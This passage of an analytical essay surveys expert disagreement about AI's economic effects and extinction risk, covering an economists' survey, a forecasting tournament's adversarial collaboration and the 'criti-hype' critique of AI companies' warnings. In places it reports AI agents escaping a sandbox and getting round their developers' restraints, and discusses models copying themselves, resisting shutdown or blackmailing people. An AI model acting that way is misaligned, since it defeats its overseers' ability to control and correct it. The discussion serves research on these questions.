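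The economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario, 3.5%, is modest for a world in which AI outperforms people at most tasks. It is lower than the American average of about 4.1% between 1951 and 1973. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect faster growth, since they agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal, and the rapid scenario comes close to strong AGI. But the economists expect large effects on work. If progress is rapid, their median forecast is that the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one will fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs.

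The survey also shows that people with similar forecasts can want different policies. Among the public, 57.1% supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with only 13.7% of economists, although the two groups' overall forecasts for growth and employment were fairly close. The economists even thought this policy would do the most, of the six they considered, to keep people in the labour force. Part of the gap may come from differing beliefs about cost or waste, but some of it probably comes from differing values.

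### Dividing up the economists' disagreement

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether economists who forecast different growth rates disagree about AI or about the economy. They used a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread in a set of forecasts into parts with different causes. It works as follows for growth in 2025–29, which they call the 2030 forecast.

Each economist gives a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for growth overall, and another three for growth if progress is rapid. An economist whose 90th percentile is 4%, for example, sees a 10% chance of growth above 4%. The team fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to each set of three numbers.

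Respondents did not give percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the team treats these two as one combined scenario and works out what each economist must believe about it. If p is the probability of rapid progress, then:

overall growth = p × growth if rapid + (1 − p) × growth if slow or moderate

An economist might expect 2.5% growth overall, give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 3.5% growth if it happens. That economist must then expect about 2.4% growth if it doesn't, because 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 2.4 is about 2.5. The team derives the spread in a similar way. Some economists' answers are inconsistent and produce a negative spread, which is impossible. The team drops these, which are between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question.

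The team then pools the remaining distributions. The pooled spread has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Its square, the variance, divides exactly into a part within the scenarios and a part between their average outcomes. Each of these divides again into individual economists' own uncertainty and differences between economists:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance | What it measures |
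|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | Own uncertainty |
| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | Disagreement about effects |
| Each economist's doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | Own uncertainty |
| Differences between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | Disagreement about capability |

The last two shares add up to 5.2%, which is everything that depends on the choice of scenario. (The paper prints 5.1%, probably because of rounding.) Only 0.3 points of that come from disagreement between economists. The rest is individual economists' own uncertainty, so it would be a mistake to compare 16.1% with 5.2% as if both measured disagreement.

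Uncertainty of this kind makes up 83.6% of the total spread. The typical economist is much less sure than the differences between the economists' best guesses suggest. The other 16.4% is disagreement, and about 98% of that concerns effects. Disagreement about growth within a scenario has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, while disagreement about which scenario will happen contributes less than 0.1.

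The results for other years and outcomes are similar. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance, while disagreement about capability accounts for 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI will do to the economy.

### Why Cunningham concluded the opposite

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and less over how quickly it will spread or how well it can substitute for people's work.

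*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07. The other two are 18 points, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from a model by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's study, does not personally expect 30% growth within ten years.

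The two highest forecasts involve AI that can do most or all work within about two decades, while Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Someone who compares the forecasts of 0.07 and 30 will naturally conclude that the forecasters have different AI in mind.

The twelve lower forecasts give a different impression. Acemoglu gets his 4.6% by assuming that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to use it for 23% of those. The second assumption is about costs and adoption as much as capability. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did the same kind of calculation using their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure. This is closer to what Karger and colleagues found among their economists.

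Much of the conflict therefore seems to come from the range of forecasts each study covers. The survey's economists did disagree about capability. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But rapid progress adds only about 1 percentage point to their typical forecast for annual growth, so a gap of 13 points in probability changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress would add 30 points, the same gap would change expected growth by about 4 points. Although these economists disagree about capability, the 0.3% share is small because they expect modest effects.

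The method also favours disagreement about effects in a few ways:

- The team combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists who disagree about which of those two is likelier will expect different growth in the combined scenario, and the method counts this as disagreement about effects. The bias is probably small. Economists at the upper and lower quartiles gave the slow scenario chances of 60% and 17%, but median growth was only 0.6 points lower in the slow scenario than in the moderate one. This would shift expected growth by about a quarter of a point, while the quartiles of the disagreement about effects are about 0.8 points apart.
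- The rapid scenario has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies, and another may imagine something close to superintelligence. If they forecast different growth for that reason, the method again counts it as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think such misunderstandings were limited, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.
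- The team capped growth at 10% when it pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. Some experts had forecast growth well above the cap. This makes sense for describing typical opinion, but it removes the kind of forecast that gives Cunningham's table its range.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent people with the most extreme expectations of AI, and that the historical data on the survey page may have drawn answers towards past growth. But the survey included AI experts, and differences between groups were small compared with those within them. In a related survey in February 2026, respondents considered rapid progress more likely, yet their economic forecasts hardly differed. This supports the view that these forecasters expect the economy to absorb even very capable AI.

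Both conclusions are probably right about the forecasts they cover. Economists with fairly conventional expectations disagree mostly about effects, while Cunningham's explanation fits the disagreement between these economists and people who forecast an explosion. It also fits the joint essay, whose two teams agree more about the consequences of strong AGI than about when it will arrive.

### Evidence that would separate the views

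Software is the obvious place to measure AI's effects, because AI is most capable there and programmers have adopted it very quickly. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that the evidence already rules out the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities pass some threshold. They divide a programmer's work into deciding what to make, making it and delivering it. AI speeds up the making, but they think improvements in capability alone won't automate the deciding or the delivering.

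Employment figures can test this claim if researchers can separate AI's effects from other causes. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a young person's employer used AI, so something else may have caused it. Since March 2025, New York's mass-layoff notices have also included a box for employers to disclose the role of AI (Willison, 2026). Employers may tick or ignore the box for reasons that have little to do with AI's actual role, so comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't would be more convincing.

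Stable employment among programmers would count against people who expect rapid job losses, such as Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. It would not count against *AI 2027*, which also predicts that people will find other tasks until strong AGI arrives. If the number of programmers fell sharply and agents took over the deciding and delivering as well, that would count strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

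To choose between them and *AI 2027*, researchers would have to measure how much automation speeds up AI research as a whole. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and the amount of code per employee has risen about eightfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents such changes as steps towards AI that can build its own successors. But if writing code is only part of the research, an eightfold increase in code might speed up progress by much less. Both teams predict this smaller speedup for partial automation but differ over what happens when AI takes on the rest, so it would be useful to measure whether overall progress starts to catch up with the growth in code.

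AI doesn't seem able to do the rest yet. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which they presented as early evidence from two case studies. Two cases are a small sample, and *AI 2027* did not predict that AI would do this reliably by now either. Repeating such studies with each new generation of agents would show whether AI is getting closer to doing this work.

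Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay also suggests tests of capability itself. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve at these tasks. An AI that consistently beat teams of good human forecasters would refute the first prediction. Raising a lot of money for charity would not refute the second, because people often give willingly.

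The conflict between Cunningham and Karger's team would be easier to resolve. A new survey could include the *AI 2027* team and others who expect explosive growth, add a fourth scenario in which strong AGI exists, and set no upper limit on growth forecasts. If economists and the *AI 2027* team gave similar forecasts for that scenario, Cunningham would be right that the two groups differ mainly about AI. If the economists still expected 3.5% growth, the groups would disagree about economics as well.

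## The view that experts reason differently about the long run

Before leading the survey of economists, Ezra Karger helped run a study of why well-informed people give such different probabilities that AI will destroy humanity this century. If they differ in how they reason and not in the evidence they have seen, a long exchange of arguments should change few minds, and it should be hard to find an event in the next few years that both sides would accept as settling the matter.

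### Two months of structured argument

The study grew out of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments for worrying, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

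In April and May 2023, FRI therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in Risk Analysis in 2025.

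FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants it recruited were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, about 35 of which FRI staff moderated. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists.

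The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
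| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics did not really move towards the other side. Their median forecast rose slightly, but their mean fell, and nearly as many lowered their forecasts as raised them. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without the discussions, so we can't tell how much the discussions contributed.

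### Whether they understood each other

FRI's first hypothesis was that the two sides disagreed because they had not engaged with each other's arguments. At the end, each participant listed the three best arguments for each side. The concerned participants' summary of the sceptics' case closely matched the sceptics' own: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics summarised the other side about as well.

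Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the hypothesis in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because FRI's own staff judged how well the summaries matched, and someone can repeat an argument correctly without having thought hard about it. It is still a much better test than Field's short reading experiment. If 80 hours of reading and debate do not turn sceptics into believers, unfamiliarity with the arguments probably does not explain their scepticism.

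Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually end in agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who took part in one reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these, and about an hour each on four questions. For each one they estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then worked out what they must believe if it did not happen, from the rule that:

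P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower her estimate to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

A good crux has to be able to change someone's forecast, and it also has to be reasonably likely to happen. FRI's score, the value of information, combines the two. It takes the size of the change in each case and averages them, weighted by how likely each case is. The published scores match a standard formula from information theory, in which the size of a change from probability p to probability q is:

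q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This gives more weight than simple subtraction does to changes among very small probabilities, where the sceptics' forecasts lie. FRI then divides the score by the score of a perfect question, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Alice's crux scores about 2% of that maximum.

Most participants had a personal crux that did better than Alice's. For at least half of the concerned group, the best one was about as informative as an event with a 20% chance that would take someone from 25% down to 6.2% if it happened, or up to 29.7% if it didn't. For at least half of the sceptics, it was about as informative as an event with a 20% chance that would take someone from 1% up to 3.37% if it happened, or down to 0.41% if it didn't. These cruxes score about 5% and 10% of the maximum, respectively. However, the two examples involve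 separate events, one for each person, and the events that mattered most to one group mostly did not matter to the other.

One hypothetical event in the study moved the two medians in opposite directions. FRI asked participants what their estimates would be if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people on two separate occasions. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%, while the median concerned participant's would fall to 17%. A plausible reason for the fall is that deaths on that scale would force governments to act before AI could do worse.

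If both medians moved this way, the gap between them would shrink from about 25 percentage points to about 16. But the groups put the chance of the event at only 0.25% and 5%, so they should expect to learn little from the question. The direction of the concerned group's change is also uncertain. When its members had only ten minutes to answer, their median rose to 37% instead of falling. Even after an hour, one member answered 6% and another 90%.

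### The best shared crux

FRI used a different score, the value of discrimination, to measure how much two people's disagreement should shrink on average once they learn whether an event happened. The best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

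FRI explains the result through a pair it calls Blake and Yael, whose expected change on this question was the median among all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
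| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

FRI combines their two estimates of the chance that evaluators find the abilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is about one point less than now, or just under 5% of the disagreement. (FRI measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives 5.35%, or 1.2 points.)

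Blake and Yael would disagree more if evaluators found the abilities. But both think evaluators probably won't find them, which would make Yael less worried, so on average their views come closer. The same is true of the two groups. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if evaluators found the abilities, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance that they would.

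The figure is so low partly for an arithmetical reason. If two people agree on how likely an event is, they should expect the gap between their risk estimates to stay the same on average, provided the gap is measured in percentage points and the person with the higher estimate doesn't become the one with the lower. They can therefore expect an event to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is. In FRI's ideal case, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They could settle their disagreement by waiting until 2030. The real participants rarely disagreed in this way, which is strong evidence that their disagreement was not mainly about the next few years.

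The 5% figure is still not a limit on what people could learn by 2030. FRI didn't ask how participants would react if several surprising things happened together, and the participants may not have thought of the best questions. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to change their forecasts. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

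Several popular topics were not cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their forecast if American growth averaged 4% or more, if AI wrote successful apps and academic review articles by itself, or if the government required tests of AI systems before deployment. The disputes over productivity and jobs therefore seem largely separate from the dispute over extinction.

Each group's most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers completely. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants saw a change of mind among trusted peers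 as a sign that important evidence had appeared, which is reasonable. But it also means that evidence that persuades one group may not persuade the other if it comes through people the other group doesn't trust.

### The same powerful AI, four centuries apart

Both groups thought it highly likely that by 2100 there will be "powerful AI", which FRI defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Someone who gives this a 90% chance is not sceptical about AI in the way that LeCun or Marcus is.

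They disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even AI that is better than people at most cognitive work may leave a "long tail" of important tasks that need a person, as happened with self-driving cars. Gaining power in the physical world might require robots, which could take longer to develop. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research, and that it could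 act through computer systems or by persuading, bribing or blackmailing people.

FRI's third hypothesis was that such long-term expectations explain the disagreement. To test it, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10:

| Period in which AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
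|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

The groups disagree partly about the danger itself, not only about when it will come. Their totals are similar, but the list combines outcomes of very different severity, and the groups differ on how likely some of them are. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 at 12%, which is 600 times the median sceptic's 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about one outcome, a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, which they put at 4% compared with 2%.

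Timing explains part of the gap. Several sceptics thought extinction by 2100 was unlikely because 2100 is too soon. One said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd to 24th centuries.

### Different starting assumptions

FRI's last hypothesis was that the groups have different worldviews. The evidence comes mostly from participants' own explanations, so it is less exact than the forecasts, but it suggests why the groups started from such different probabilities.

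The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expected new technologies to spread slowly, and they thought people would respond to threats as they appeared. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarises an interview with Karger, adds that sceptics generally think the world is more resilient to catastrophe.

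The concerned participants pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents when humans spread across the world, and asked why people should expect to do better alongside something more intelligent than themselves. Blake objected that humans have never tried to hunt down every last cockroach. The usual reply is that AI might destroy people without wanting them dead, as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. The analogy alone doesn't settle whether humans would be more like the mammals or the cockroaches. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species have died out since humans arose, so even this difference in reasoning depended partly on what evidence people had.

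The groups also disagreed about arguments with many steps. Sceptics tended to treat extinction as the result of a long series of events that all have to happen. If five things have to go wrong and each has a 25% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. Concerned participants tended to treat survival that way instead. If four things have to go right and each has a 93% chance, humanity has about a 75% chance of surviving, which leaves a 25% risk. The numbers are only illustrations, but the resulting risks are close to the groups' real medians. Both calculations are valid, and they differ only because the two groups expect different things to happen by default.

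Both ways of multiplying can mislead. A forecaster can easily make an outcome look unlikely by dividing the path to it into more steps, especially if they treat the steps as independent when the same cause could bring about several of them. A better test would have each participant calculate the risk both ways and explain any mismatch.

Sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments that nobody had confirmed by observation. Instrumental convergence was the main example. Concerned participants thought it was a good reason to expect a very capable AI to seek resources and resist shutdown. Sceptics accepted that an AI could behave this way, but did not think the theory showed it was likely.

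Some evidence suggests that these attitudes extend beyond AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compared how participants in the 2022 tournament answered a question about a catastrophe that seems to have little to do with AI. The third most worried about AI gave it a 0.14% chance by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third. This may show a general difference in pessimism, but it may also reflect people's trouble stating very small probabilities.

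### Sceptics who think 1% is high

Very little of the disagreement seemed to be about values. A sceptic whom FRI calls Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Blake, who considered himself concerned about AI risk, objected to the names of the two groups. Another sceptic argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

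That example matches the median sceptic's forecast. FRI asked for the chance that AI will kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the median answer was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. People who disagree by a factor of 32 could therefore support many of the same precautions. They would probably still disagree about precautions that would sacrifice a great deal, such as halting AI development for decades, because the benefit of preventing a disaster is proportional to its probability.

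*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from very different material. It analysed arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that the two sides differed mainly in their predictions and their beliefs about cause and effect, not in their morals.

### Objections to the study

The study had only 22 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed a median noticeably. FRI chose them because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. The concerned group came largely through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and from the effective altruism community. The sceptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, and anyone convinced by the arguments there would not have qualified, so those who did were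 probably unusually hard to persuade.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were generalists, while all the concerned participants were specialists. The study therefore can't separate scepticism from a superforecaster's habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened. It also offers little evidence about sceptics who build AI systems, such as LeCun.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the definitions and found the focus on extinction misleading. The reader agreed with the concerned group about most things but thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction. The groups were still far apart on the question about 60% of people dying, which partly answers the objection. But that question also leaves out futures in which people survive and lose control.

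The same reader asked whether AI would count as displacing humans as the main force in the world if people followed the advice of AI that serves them well, gradually merged with AI, or chose AI successors. Two people who imagine the same future could answer 2045 and 2450 if only one of them counts these cases. Some of the 405-year gap may therefore come from different standards, although FRI tried to fix the meaning in its question by comparing AI's power over humans to humans' power over other species in 2023.

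The largest problem is that nobody knows whether people can forecast the long run accurately. Most research on forecasting skill covers events up to two years away. Participants also had to predict how they would react to events that had not happened, and some predicted badly. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several lowered them that same spring because policymakers had started to pay attention.

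### What the tournament's first results show

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. This table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

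| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. By Bayes's rule, this is a reason to trust the specialists' expectations about AI progress more, but not a very strong one, because the results are closely related and can all be explained by language models improving faster than expected.

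The specialists were almost exactly as accurate as the other group across the 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Both groups overestimated how fast green hydrogen would become cheap and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. So the sceptics' habit of expecting slow change worked well on many questions but badly on AI.

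FRI also found that the most accurate participants did not differ from the rest in their views about long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' short-run accuracy therefore can't settle the argument about extinction.

This may change as more questions resolve in 2030. A score based on all 38 questions also mixes skill at forecasting AI, which is more relevant here, with skill at forecasting hydrogen prices. But even perfect forecasts of AI progress wouldn't resolve much of the disagreement, since most sceptics already expected powerful AI this century. Faster progress undermines their view that 2100 is too soon, but it doesn't show whether such AI will have dangerous goals.

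### How the events of 2026 compare with the cruxes

The best shared crux remains open until the end of 2030. It requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can, outside a test, copy themselves, fund themselves, and keep running when their developer tries to shut them down. The break-in at Hugging Face does not meet this condition by itself, because escaping from a sandbox does not show that agents can do any of these things. A sceptic whom FRI calls James warned in 2023 that models might have the abilities only in a very weak form. If an evaluator does conclude that models have them, the two sides may well argue about how strong they are.

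Another of the study's questions, closer to what happened, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost them at least $10 million, after it showed "power-seeking behavior". FRI's list of such behaviour includes hacking on the system's own initiative and getting round its developers' attempts to restrain it. The Hugging Face agents arguably did both, though LeCun would presumably disagree. A yes also requires an attempt to disable or destroy the system itself, and stopping a single run might not count. Even a clear yes would have moved the median sceptic only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The concerned median would have become 30%, which is 150 times the sceptics' figure.

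Mathematics offers a clearer example. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave only 10%. The proofs of 2026, which surprised many mathematicians, probably count, depending on the exact criteria. Yet on these forecasts, such a success had little bearing on the argument about extinction. The sceptics had said it would move their median estimate of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's estimate would have been slightly lower with the success than without it.

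Participants made these predictions about their own reactions in 2023, and they may have been wrong again. FRI could find out by asking the same 22 people the same question now. If the sceptics were still near 0.1% after a year of escaped agents and machine-made proofs, the case that the two sides reason differently would be much stronger. If several of them had moved to 5% or 10%, the study would have underestimated how much of the disagreement ordinary evidence can resolve.

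## The view that warnings of danger are part of the hype

Some critics of the AI industry think that people who promise AI will solve every problem and people who warn it will kill everyone share the same inflated picture of the technology, and that the companies selling it profit from both the promises and the warnings. Surveys and forecasting studies instead treat worried experts and sceptics as opponents. If the critics are right, an AI company's warning of danger is mostly evidence about its marketing.

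### One picture of AI with two endings

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that relies on a technology's hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's claims about what its product will do and then describes the result as a nightmare. For example, a critic who says social networks control their users' behaviour is also telling advertisers that their money is well spent. Vice later devoted a podcast episode to applying the idea to AI.

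The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They call the two camps "boosters" and "doomers", and argue that both see AI as imminent, inevitable and immensely powerful, differing only over whether it will save us or destroy us. Anyone who accepts that shared view, they argue, has stopped asking whether the systems work or whether anyone should build them. The review in Scroll.in, like the essay in Prospect, says that hype distracts people from present harms, including racial and gender stereotypes and damage to the environment.

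Bender and Hanna also doubt that the doomers are sincere. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they write that people worried about humanity's future should be building political support for cutting carbon emissions. Bender and Hanna instead see a rush towards larger models that use more energy.

The release of GPT-2, an early language model, gives this view some support. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. According to Futurism, Marcus similarly thinks much of the alarm about AI taking people's jobs is propaganda.

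Boosters and doomers both assume that AI is powerful, but their agreement doesn't show that the assumption is false. One farmer may hope that a storm will fill the reservoir while another fears that it will flood the fields. Both believe a storm is coming, and whether they are right depends on the weather. Likewise, whether boosters and doomers are right about AI's power depends on what it can do.

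### What a company gains from calling its product dangerous

A warning that an AI model is good at hacking gives customers a reason to buy it, because the same model may be the best defence. A warning about extinction also suggests that a product is powerful, but it gives customers no obvious reason to buy it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools.

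Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, though he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. The price in his comparison is misleading. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says that Glasswing involved up to $100 million in credits for using AI. That makes it a subsidy rather than a fee, though free credits can still win customers.

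The technology writer Drew Breunig described a more lasting incentive in comments that Willison (2026) passed on. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In independent tests, Mythos Preview got further into a simulated network the more tokens it could use. If this also holds for finding flaws in software, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Stronger attackers would then increase Anthropic's sales to defenders.

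Companies can present the same ability as a danger to the public and an advantage to investors or customers. Recursive self-improvement is among the developments that worry safety researchers most. In November Willison (2026) quoted a passage, apparently by Anthropic, which says that approaching recursive self-improvement could speed up the discovery of ways to get more from the same computing power. The passage describes these discoveries as a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate.

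However, withholding a model costs money. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcast host Robert Wiblin as saying that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. A company growing that fast could probably have sold a lot of access to Mythos Preview, though Anthropic would have lost less revenue by withholding it if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway.

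### How much a motive to exaggerate proves

A commercial motive can weaken a company's warning as evidence by making the company more likely to issue it when there is no danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1:4. If the company would announce a danger 90% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there isn't, the announcement is three times as likely if the danger is real. By Bayes's rule, the announcement raises the odds to 3:4, or about 43%. If the company would make the announcement 90% of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 20%.

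A strong motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning or weaken other evidence.

A commercial motive also doesn't explain every warning. Bill Joy published his in 2000, long before anyone sold LLMs, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. They may be wrong, but they weren't advertising a product.

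Critics of the warnings also have interests. Altman sells a rival to Claude, Bender and Hanna sell a book about hype, and Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting LLMs. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says that Bender and Hanna describe AI as it was in 2020 and admit to not using it. If true, this would make their judgement of what AI can do less reliable, especially as the book went to press in late 2024. It would matter much less for their arguments about working conditions or energy, which don't require them to have used a chatbot.

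### What independent tests found about Mythos Preview

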